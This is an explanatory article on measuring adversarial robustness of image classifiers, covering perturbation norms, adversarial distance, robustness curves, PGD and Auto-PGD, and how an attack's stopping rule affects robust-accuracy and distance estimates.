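# Measuring the smallest adversarial perturbation, and when an attack should stop

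## What adversarial distance and robust accuracy measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and they made such a picture from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

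An adversarial attack searches for adversarial examples. Researchers use attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps its correct answers when its inputs change slightly. They report it as either adversarial distance or robust accuracy. The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every change up to a chosen size. For most modern networks, nobody can compute either number exactly, so researchers use attacks to estimate them. The estimate depends on how the attack searches and when it stops.

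### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x be the image, y its correct label and f_c(x) the score for class c. An attack adds a perturbation δ, with one entry per pixel value, and succeeds if the classifier predicts a class other than y for x + δ. Every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

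Comparing perturbations requires a measure of size. Four are common:

- ℓ0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero. A small ℓ0 limit permits a few altered dots, each as glaring as the attacker likes, on an otherwise untouched image.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. It favours strong changes to a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It favours a faint disturbance over the whole picture, rather like a slight blur.
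- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. Every pixel may become a shade lighter or darker at once, but none by more than the limit.

The comparisons with salt and pepper and with blurring come from Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first ten years. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged, but the literature treats it as one.)

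The same perturbation has a very different size in each norm, so a distance can be interpreted only if its norm is known. MNIST, for example, is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel of one image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, an ℓ1 norm of 78.4 and an ℓ0 count of 784. For any perturbation, the ℓ∞ norm is at most the ℓ2 norm, which is at most the ℓ1 norm (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness Curves*).

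Papers often give ℓ∞ sizes as multiples of 1/255, the smallest step between colour values in ordinary 8-bit digital images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving each colour value by roughly this step.

### Adversarial distance

With a norm chosen, the adversarial distance of x is the solution of a constrained minimisation:

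d(x) = min ‖δ‖, subject to: the highest score at x + δ belongs to a class other than y, and x + δ is a valid image.

A tie between the correct class and another counts as an error here, so that the minimum exists. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance 0. Some papers, including *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024), use a slightly different definition, in which δ has to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The two definitions agree on every input that the classifier initially gets right.

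For a two-class linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and chooses the class by its sign, the distance has an exact formula. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 norm of w. For the ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the ℓ1 norm of w, and for the ℓ1 distance, it is the largest absolute weight. Suppose there are two inputs, with weights 3 and 4, and w·x + b = 5. The ℓ2 distance is then 5/5 = 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, about 0.71, which the attacker reaches by changing both inputs by the same amount. The ℓ1 distance is 5/4 = 1.25, which the attacker reaches by changing only the second input, because it has the larger weight.

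A deep network has no such formula. Its decision boundary is curved, and the nearest point on it may lie in any direction from x, in a space of hundreds or many thousands of dimensions. Szegedy and colleagues posed a version of the minimisation above for deep networks, called it hard to solve exactly, and used an approximation.

### From distances to the robustness curve

Robust accuracy also requires choosing a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation norm the attacker may use. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of norm at most ε.

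Some perturbation within the budget ε causes an error on x exactly when d(x) ≤ ε, because d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that does. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε. If we know the distance of every test input, we know the robust accuracy at every budget and can plot it against ε as a robustness curve.

Take five invented test images with ℓ∞ distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first one wrong without any attack. The curve falls by one fifth each time the budget reaches another distance:

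| Budget ε (units of 1/255) | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 2 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 2 to just under 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 5 to just under 9 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 9 to just under 14 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 14 and above | 0 of 5 | 0% |

At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary accuracy, 80%. The area under it is 6/255, which equals the mean of the five distances, as it would for any set of distances. The mean distance therefore summarizes the whole curve, while robust accuracy at a single ε is one point on it. Siedel and colleagues compare two hypothetical classifiers, one that withstands perturbations just short of the budget on every input and one that withstands none. Both have a robust accuracy of 0% at that budget, but their mean distances are far apart.

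The curve has several names. Biggio and Roli call it a security evaluation curve, and McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) call it an accuracy-perturbation curve in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*. Göpfert and colleagues, who introduced the term "robustness curve", plot the share of errors, so their curve rises where the one above falls.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. The customary ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but Risse and colleagues found no stated reason for these choices.

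### Searching within a budget

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, where the loss L is a number that grows as the scores fit the correct label less well. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

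x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes each input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Each change is tiny, but in a linear model they all shift the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the total shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. Logistic regression is linear, so the method finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST, and a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

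In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, and a single long step may go wrong. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the iterate, the perturbed image after t steps, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value separately. If a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 3, then three steps upward would take it to 103, 106 and 109, and the projection puts the last of these back to 108. A second clipping keeps every value in the valid range for images. (The name has "descent" in it because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

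### Two different questions

PGD is used to test whether any perturbation of norm at most ε, a fixed budget, causes a misclassification. The attacker maximises the loss within that budget and then checks the label. The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so misclassification is the constraint and the norm is the quantity to minimise.

Both questions appeared in the literature at about the same time. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm question in 2013. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that made the network predict it. The distance defined above is the smallest such value over all wrong labels. They approximated the perturbation for the chosen label by using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, and they searched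 over the weight. On one small MNIST network, the average distortion was 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square), which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6.

The fixed-budget question came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) lowered the score that a detector gives to a malicious file while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. Their algorithm already had gradient steps followed by a projection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the same scheme central to deep learning. In their training method, an inner maximisation finds a damaging perturbation within the budget, and an outer minimisation trains the network against it. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks, also works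 at a fixed budget.

Biggio and colleagues went beyond finding the boundary because a defender can stop a sample that has only just crossed it by shifting the decision threshold a little. A real attacker would rather use all the change available to have the sample misclassified with high confidence. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They consider minimal perturbations suited to studying a model's sensitivity and high-confidence attacks suited to assessing its security. The argument is sound for an attacker who faces an adjustable threshold or whose copy of the model may be inaccurate. It has less force for the two measures defined here, since neither considers how confident the wrong answer is.

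If attacks were exact, it would hardly matter whether we measured the smallest adversarial perturbation or tested whether one exists within a given budget. The smallest distance would give the answer for every budget, and exact yes-or-no answers at chosen budgets would give the distance by binary search: if 8/255 is too small and 16/255 is enough, the next budget to test is 12/255, and so on. Real attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so their errors can only make a model look more robust than it is.

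### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

The norm of any successful perturbation δ is an upper bound on the adversarial distance, because the smallest successful perturbation cannot be larger than δ. Anyone can verify the bound by feeding x + δ to the classifier and checking that the label is wrong. The bound may be loose. For example, the fast gradient sign method moves nearly every value by the full ε, and its success shows that the distance is at most ε but not how much smaller a perturbation would have been enough.

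A failed attack shows only that one search, with a particular starting point and number of steps, found no adversarial example. There may still be one elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

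Estimated distances are thus never too small, and the curve drawn from them never lies below the true one. Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is 46% or less. Whether an overestimated distance affects the estimated robust accuracy depends on the budget. Suppose an attack returns 0, 3, 5, 12 and 20 for the five images above, whose true distances are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14. At a budget of 8, the estimated robust accuracy is 40%, which is correct even though three of the distances are wrong. At a budget of 10, the estimate is still 40%, but the true value is 20%.

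Failed attacks are especially hard to interpret when a model has gradient masking, which means its gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. The gradients may, for instance, be close to zero or point the wrong way. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term, describes how to get around this by building adversarial examples on a substitute model with usable gradients and transferring them to the masked model.

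Only a proof can establish a lower bound on the adversarial distance. This certified lower bound is a radius around x within which no adversarial example exists. Such proofs can require too much computation for large networks, and some methods estimate a lower bound without proving it. CLEVER, a popular score of this kind, samples gradients near x and extrapolates from them. Siedel and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes cases where the score is too high.

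When an input has both a certificate and a successful attack, its true adversarial distance lies between the certified radius and the size of the attack's perturbation. If the certified radius is 4/255 and the perturbation is 11/255, the input is robust at a budget of 4/255 and not at 11/255, but its robustness at the commonly used budget of 8/255 is unknown.

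## What follows from stopping at the first misclassification

An iterative attack produces a series of perturbed images, and the classifier may misclassify several of them. The attacker can stop at the first misclassified image, or run the remaining steps and then choose which image to report. This choice affects robust accuracy and adversarial distance differently, and most of the effects follow from the definitions alone.

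### Four stopping rules

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the iterates, where T is the maximum number of steps, and call an iterate a success if the classifier gets it wrong. Four rules cover the usual choices:

- First success: end the attack at the first success and return it.
- Last iterate: run all T steps and check only x_T.
- Any success: run all T steps and record whether at least one iterate was a success.
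- Smallest success: run all T steps and return the success with the smallest perturbation.

Siedel and colleagues' algorithm takes one PGD step, checks the label, and repeats from the new image until the first misclassification. DeepFool, a well-known minimum-norm attack, stops in the same way. The attack in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) instead stores the closest adversarial example it has found and replaces it only when a new one lies closer to the original image.

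The rules can give four different results for one run. Here is an invented run of six steps with a budget of 0.10:

| Step | Norm of the perturbation | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | right |
| 2 | 0.06 | right |
| 3 | 0.09 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.07 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.10 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.10 | right |

First success ends the run at step 3 and returns a perturbation of 0.09. Smallest success returns the image from step 4, with a perturbation of 0.07. Any success records that the attack worked, but not how large a perturbation it needed. Last iterate uses only step 6, where the classifier is right again, so the attack counts as a failure.

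### The effect on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at ε depends only on whether the attack succeeds within the budget. PGD projects every iterate back into the allowed ball, so a success at any step is enough to count the image as not robust. The first-success, any-success and smallest-success rules all record a success in exactly the same runs, so they give the same robust accuracy. The steps skipped by stopping at the first success could not have changed it.

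Last iterate can only find fewer successes. If x_T is a success then the run contains one, but the run may contain one when x_T is not. For a fixed-budget attack this gives the following order:

true robust accuracy ≤ estimate from first, any or smallest success ≤ estimate from last iterate

The equality among the three rules in the middle holds when they are applied to the same run, with the same starting point, step sizes and random numbers, provided every iterate stays within the budget. Suppose a minimum-norm attack, which has no such limit, first succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.12 and later with one of size 0.08. At a budget of 0.10, the image counts as robust under the first-success rule but not under the smallest-success rule.

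A success can disappear when a long step carries the iterate through a narrow region of wrong answers and out the other side. It can also disappear while the quantity the attack maximises is still rising. For many attacks, that quantity is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and its two rivals have 0.45 and 0.15. The classifier is wrong, and the loss is 0.92. A few steps later, the correct label has 0.35 and the rivals have 0.33 and 0.32. The loss has risen to 1.05, but the classifier is now right. Even an attack that returned the iterate with the highest loss would miss the success.

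*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes a test called Silent Success for this fault. The test checks every iterate on the attack's path and flags the attack if any iterate fools the classifier but the returned image does not.

Checking each iterate takes almost no extra computation, because PGD already computes the classifier's scores at every iterate to get the gradient. Only the final image needs an extra evaluation. Stopping at the first success also saves computation. If an image is misclassified at step 3 of 100, the attacker can use the other 97 steps for new random starts on images that the classifier still gets right, which may lower the accuracy estimate further.

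An attack that continues past the first misclassification makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. *AttackBench* (2024) defines this as the aim of a fixed-budget attack, but robust accuracy does not depend on the model's confidence.

### The effect on the distance

Every success gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so the run above gives three: 0.09, 0.07 and 0.10. The smallest success gives the tightest bound, here 0.07. The first success gives the same bound if the perturbation never shrinks afterwards, as when an attack moves straight outwards from the original image.

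A fixed-budget attack that runs to the end usually gives a loose upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes that such attacks use the whole budget to lower the confidence in the correct label, so they typically end on the surface of the allowed ball. The reported norm is then ε, even if a smaller perturbation would change the label. Siedel and colleagues left the PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, out of their distance measurements because those attacks did not stop when the label changed.

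The five images in the earlier example have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. An attack with a budget of 10 might succeed whenever an adversarial example exists within that budget, but use the whole budget whenever it perturbs an image. It would then return norms of 0, 10, 10 and 10 for the first four images and fail on the last. This gives the correct robust accuracy at a budget of 10, which is 20%. But a robustness curve drawn from these norms would stay at 80% for every budget below 10, although the true value at a budget of 6 is 40%.

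When an attack fails on an image, it gives no upper bound on that image's distance, so a mean distance needs a convention for failures. Leaving failures out can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack finds the exact distance for the first four images and fails on the fifth, the mean over its successes is 4. A weaker attack that also fails on the image at distance 9, but matches the first attack on the other three, has a mean of about 2.3.

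The following table gives what each rule supports for a fixed-budget attack:

| Rule | Robust accuracy at ε | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| First success | Valid estimate from above, equal to that of any success on the same run | Valid upper bound, but it may include overshoot and ignores closer successes later in the run |
| Last iterate | Valid estimate from above, but too high whenever an earlier success disappears | Valid upper bound if the last iterate is a success, usually close to ε; otherwise no bound |
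| Any success | Valid estimate from above, as low as the run allows | Shows only that the distance is at most ε, unless the attack also stores the image |
| Smallest success | Same as any success, and it also gives estimates at smaller budgets | Tightest upper bound available from the run |

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build the robustness curves in *Adversarial Frontiers* from such upper bounds, using the smallest perturbation an attack finds for each image.

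### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier makes it possible to compare these bounds with the true distance. The formulas given earlier for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are cases of a single rule. For a score s = w·x + b, the ℓp distance to the boundary is

d_p(x) = |s| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses Hölder's inequality to show that a perturbation of ℓp norm r can change the score by at most r‖w‖_q, and that some perturbation achieves that change. The smallest perturbation that brings the score s to zero therefore has norm |s|/‖w‖_q.

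With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the correct class. Croce and Hein calculate the distance to each boundary as

(score of the correct class − score of the rival) / ‖difference between the gradients of the two scores‖_q

The nearest rival class is the one with the smallest ratio. This ratio is the exact distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier, as long as the perturbed image stays within the allowed pixel range, but only an estimate for a deep network, because the gradients change as the image changes.

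The ratio can also be exact for some deep networks. The units in a ReLU network leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network is linear in a region around a typical input. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the ratio equals the true distance to the decision boundary if it is no larger than the distance to the edge of that region. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the true distance.

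### Overshoot from the step size

Suppose the weights are again 3 and 4, but the score is now 0.5, and the classifier is right as long as the score is positive. Neither pixel is near 0 or 1. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the attacker reaches it by lowering the pixels by 0.06 and 0.08. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5/7, about 0.0714, and the attacker lowers both pixels by that amount.

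On the same input, each step of a sign attack with step size 0.03 lowers both pixels by 0.03 and the score by 7 × 0.03 = 0.21. The score goes from 0.5 to 0.29, then 0.08, then −0.13. First success stops after three steps and returns 0.09, which is 26% above the true ℓ∞ distance. Smallest success also returns 0.09, because the perturbation only grows after that.

Siedel and colleagues chose steps of 0.0003 for ℓ∞. Each step of that size lowers the score by 0.0021, so the attack stops after 239 steps at 0.0717, which is less than half a percent too high. If the attack instead uses steps of 0.03 and continues until it reaches a budget of 0.1, it returns 0.1, which is 40% too high.

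The error can never exceed one step in this example, because the attack moves in the best possible direction for the ℓ∞ norm. In general, a first success may be too large for two reasons. Let δ be its perturbation, and let δ_c be the perturbation at the point where the last step crossed the boundary. Then

‖δ‖ − d = (‖δ‖ − ‖δ_c‖) + (‖δ_c‖ − d).

The difference ‖δ‖ − ‖δ_c‖ is the overshoot. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the length of the last step, so smaller steps reduce it. The difference ‖δ_c‖ − d is the detour, the extra distance from crossing the boundary somewhere other than its nearest point. Smaller steps do not necessarily reduce the detour.

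Overshoot also makes the measured distances cluster. If an attack moves straight outwards in ℓ∞ steps of 0.03, it can only return 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and so on, so images with true distances of 0.065 and 0.089 both get 0.09. Siedel and colleagues saw this clustering in their measurements when they used large steps.

Very small steps raise a different problem when the attacker has to save the result as an 8-bit image, because rounding can undo the attack. In the example above, 0.0717 is about 18.3 levels of brightness. If the original pixels lie on 8-bit levels, rounding reduces the change to 18 levels, or 0.0706. The score is then slightly above zero, and the classifier is right again. The smallest change that works on the saved image is 19 levels, about 0.0745. *PGD-Imp* (2024) describes a version of PGD that stops at the first success but checks for one only in later iterations, once the perturbation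 is large enough to survive rounding. Siedel and colleagues allow steps below one level because they measure distance in a continuous input space. Both definitions are reasonable, but their results are not interchangeable when distances are only a few levels.

### Bisection back towards the input

An attacker can remove overshoot without taking hundreds of small steps. The straight line from the original image to a successful adversarial one starts where the classifier is right and ends where it is wrong. Croce and Hein point out that, because the classifier's scores change continuously, this line must cross the decision boundary at a point closer to the original than the adversarial image is. Every image on the line is also valid, because each pixel stays between two allowed values.

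Bisection finds such a crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint. The search starts from the attack that filled its budget of 0.1. The classifier is right at 0.05, so the next test is at 0.075, where it is wrong, and the one after is at 0.0625, where it is right. After eleven tests, the smallest successful perturbation found is 0.0714 to four decimal places. Each test needs one evaluation of the classifier and no gradient, so the search takes far less computation than 239 small steps.

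Because the example is linear, a single interpolation is even quicker. The score is 0.5 at the original image and −0.2 at the end of the line, so a straight line through these values reaches zero at 0.1 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.0714. A network's scores do not follow a straight line exactly, so Croce and Hein finish their attack with three such interpolations.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, combine PGD with bisection to estimate distances during training. They run PGD at an initial budget and keep only the direction of the perturbation it finds. They then search along that direction, back towards the input if the attack succeeded, or outwards up to a maximum length if it failed. They note that the result may not be the smallest perturbation.

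Bisecting along the line from the original input to a misclassified one gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, in part because the line may cross the decision boundary more than once. Suppose the classifier is wrong for perturbations of size 0.03 to 0.04, right from there to 0.07, and wrong again up to 0.1. Bisection first tests 0.05, where the classifier is right, so it searches only larger perturbations and ends at 0.07, even though a perturbation of 0.03 on the same line also succeeds. The nearest adversarial example may also lie in a different direction.

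### When smaller steps do not help

For example, a classifier might score a two-pixel image for the correct class and two rivals, A and B. The correct class's score stays constant. A's score is 1 below it and rises by 5 for each unit added to the first pixel. B's score is 2 below it and rises by 20 for each unit added to the second pixel. The distance to A's boundary is 1/5 = 0.2, and the distance to B's is 2/20 = 0.1. These distances are the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because each gradient has only one nonzero entry.

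Suppose the attack always tries to close the smallest gap in score. It starts with A and changes only the first pixel. That brings A closer and leaves B where it was, so the attack never switches to B. It stops at the boundary at 0.2, twice the true distance, whether its steps are 0.02 or 0.0001. The overshoot is zero and the detour is 0.1.

Continuing the attack after the first misclassification does not find a smaller perturbation here, because the attack keeps changing the first pixel and finds only larger ones. Bisection does not find one either, because the classifier is correct everywhere on that line before 0.2. The measured robust accuracy is also too high. At a budget of 0.15, the attack finds no misclassification under any of the four stopping rules and counts the image as robust, although changing the second pixel by 0.1 would cause an error.

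A different loss can avoid the mistake. The cross-entropy loss depends on every class's score, so its gradient points towards both A and B. Sign steps on this loss raise both pixels and reach B's boundary at an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. The attack can also choose the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm, as Croce and Hein do at every step of their attack. The ratio is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the attack would start with B.

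Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the gap as a distance to cover and the gradient norm as the speed at which the attack covers it. Their method computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring rivals and attacks the nine with the best ratios, whereas AutoAttack's targeted attacks go after the nine with the highest scores. They show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed and their method succeeded. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the ones that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks never tried them. These two selected photographs show that the mistake in the two-pixel example also happens with real networks, but not how common it is. The ratio is not a complete remedy, because Melamed and colleagues compute it only at the original image, and the gradients may change on the way to the boundary.

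### Bisection over the budget

An attacker can also estimate the distance by repeating a fixed-budget attack at different budgets in a binary search. Each test requires a full attack instead of one evaluation of the classifier, but the attack searches afresh each time and may find a better direction. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (2019) uses a simpler version with the fast gradient sign method, raising the budget if the first attempt fails and then lowering it in small steps while the attack succeeds.

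If an attack always found an adversarial example when one existed within the budget, the search would place the smallest distance between a budget that is too small and one that is large enough. With real attacks, only the upper end is reliable, because a failure at the lower end may mean that the attack missed an adversarial example. Zhao lists some reasons for a miss: the optimisation may be badly conditioned, the model may mask its gradients, or the attack may be too weak.

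The classifier with rivals A and B shows how wrong the lower end of the interval can be. Suppose an attacker bisects between 0 and 0.3, using the attack that follows the smallest gap. The attack fails at 0.15, succeeds at 0.225, fails at 0.1875 and succeeds at about 0.206. After two more runs, the interval extends from about 0.197 to 0.202. It looks precise, but the true distance is 0.1, and more rounds would only close in on 0.2. The attacker can report that the distance is at most 0.202, but would need a certificate to give a lower bound.

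Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. This would be true if the attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, since a perturbation of norm 3/255 also fits within a budget of 4/255. But a real attack may succeed at 3/255 and fail at 4/255, because changing the budget changes where the projection acts and often the step size and starting point too. If the search tries 4/255 first and fails, it can rule out the smaller budgets and miss the success at 3/255. An evaluator who has already run the attack at several budgets can correct part of this error by keeping every adversarial example and counting it at all budgets at least as large as its norm. The corrected robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, but it is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at each budget.

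## PGD, AutoAttack and their stopping rules

To run PGD, the evaluator has to pick a loss, a step size, a number of steps and a starting point, and a poor choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. AutoAttack fixes nearly all of these choices in advance.

### Running PGD

PGD usually uses cross-entropy loss. The earlier formula is for an ℓ∞ budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, so every step has the same length. The projection then shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

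The step size alone can change the measured accuracy by a couple of percentage points. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist it. The network's accuracy was 51.14% after twenty steps of 0.003 (about 0.77/255) and 49.36% after twenty steps of 2/255. For any attack, the lower accuracy is the better estimate of robustness.

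PGD increases the loss from its starting point and may get stuck at a local maximum, so evaluators often repeat it from random points in the allowed ball. An image then counts as robust only if every run fails to find an adversarial example. For ℓ∞, a random start adds an independent random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.

Random starts help when measuring robust accuracy but distort measurements of distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each one changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the largest change will on average be 99.97% of ε, so the perturbation is already close to the ℓ∞ limit before the attack computes a gradient. Stopping at the first misclassification will then nearly always return a norm close to ε, however small the steps are. An evaluator who wants an ℓ∞ distance from PGD should start at the original image.

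Even from there, a full run soon uses the whole budget. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit on the fourth step.

### Auto-PGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. In the paper's experiments, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer did not make it much stronger. PGD also does not adjust when progress stalls. The paper's replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run, and the user chooses only the number of steps.

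The step size η starts at 2ε. Each update after the first has two parts:

v = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (v − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The point v is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a momentum term, which is a quarter of its previous movement. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and η has fallen to 4. One pixel was 4 levels above its original value at the previous step and is now 2 levels above it, and its gradient points upwards. Ordinary PGD would take it to 6. Auto-PGD takes it to 2 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 4.5, where the last term is negative because the pixel's previous movement was downwards. Momentum reduces the jumping back and forth that large steps cause.

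At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD considers whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint this means fewer than 17 of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

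After halving the step size, the attack continues from the iterate with the highest loss so far. The long early period with large steps explores the ball, and the shorter periods with smaller steps refine the best point found.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy over all 43 networks was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD. On most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse, the best fixed step size was 2ε. They suspect gradient masking in those networks, because steps that large make PGD more like a random search.

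Auto-PGD's initial step size also determines what stopping at the first success could gain. The step is 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball along each pixel, so a sign step takes a pixel to the edge from anywhere inside. The first perturbation therefore has a norm of ε, unless a zero gradient or the limits on pixel values prevent this. Stopping there after a success would save 99 steps but give no better bound on the distance than a full run.

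The published algorithm returns the iterate with the highest loss. With cross-entropy, the classifier may classify that iterate correctly even though an earlier one fooled it, as the three-class example showed. Croce and Hein define robust accuracy as the share of points for which the attack found no adversarial example, which is the any-success rule. To apply this rule with cross-entropy, a program has to store misclassified iterates separately from the highest-loss one.

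### The scale of the scores

Cross-entropy has another weakness, which better step sizes cannot repair. Write z_c for the score of class c and p_c for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇L = sum over rival classes c of p_c (∇z_c − ∇z_y).

Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in a direction that raises one incorrect class's score relative to the correct class's, and is weighted by the incorrect class's probability. When the classifier is very confident in the correct class, all the weights are tiny.

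Suppose the correct class has a score of 12 and its two rivals have 9 and 5. The stronger rival has a probability of about 0.05, so the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's predictions and adversarial distances unchanged, but it reduces the rival's probability to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD stays where it is.

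Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work far better. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unperturbed images to 79.67%, but with a different loss it lowered accuracy to 41.16%.

They call the basic form of that loss the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another name for the scores):

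DLR = −(z_y − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, DLR equals −(12 − 9)/(12 − 5), or −0.43, and it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100 or a constant is added to them. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive only when it is wrong. So if a run contains any successful iterates, the iterate with the highest DLR is one of them, which cross-entropy does not guarantee.

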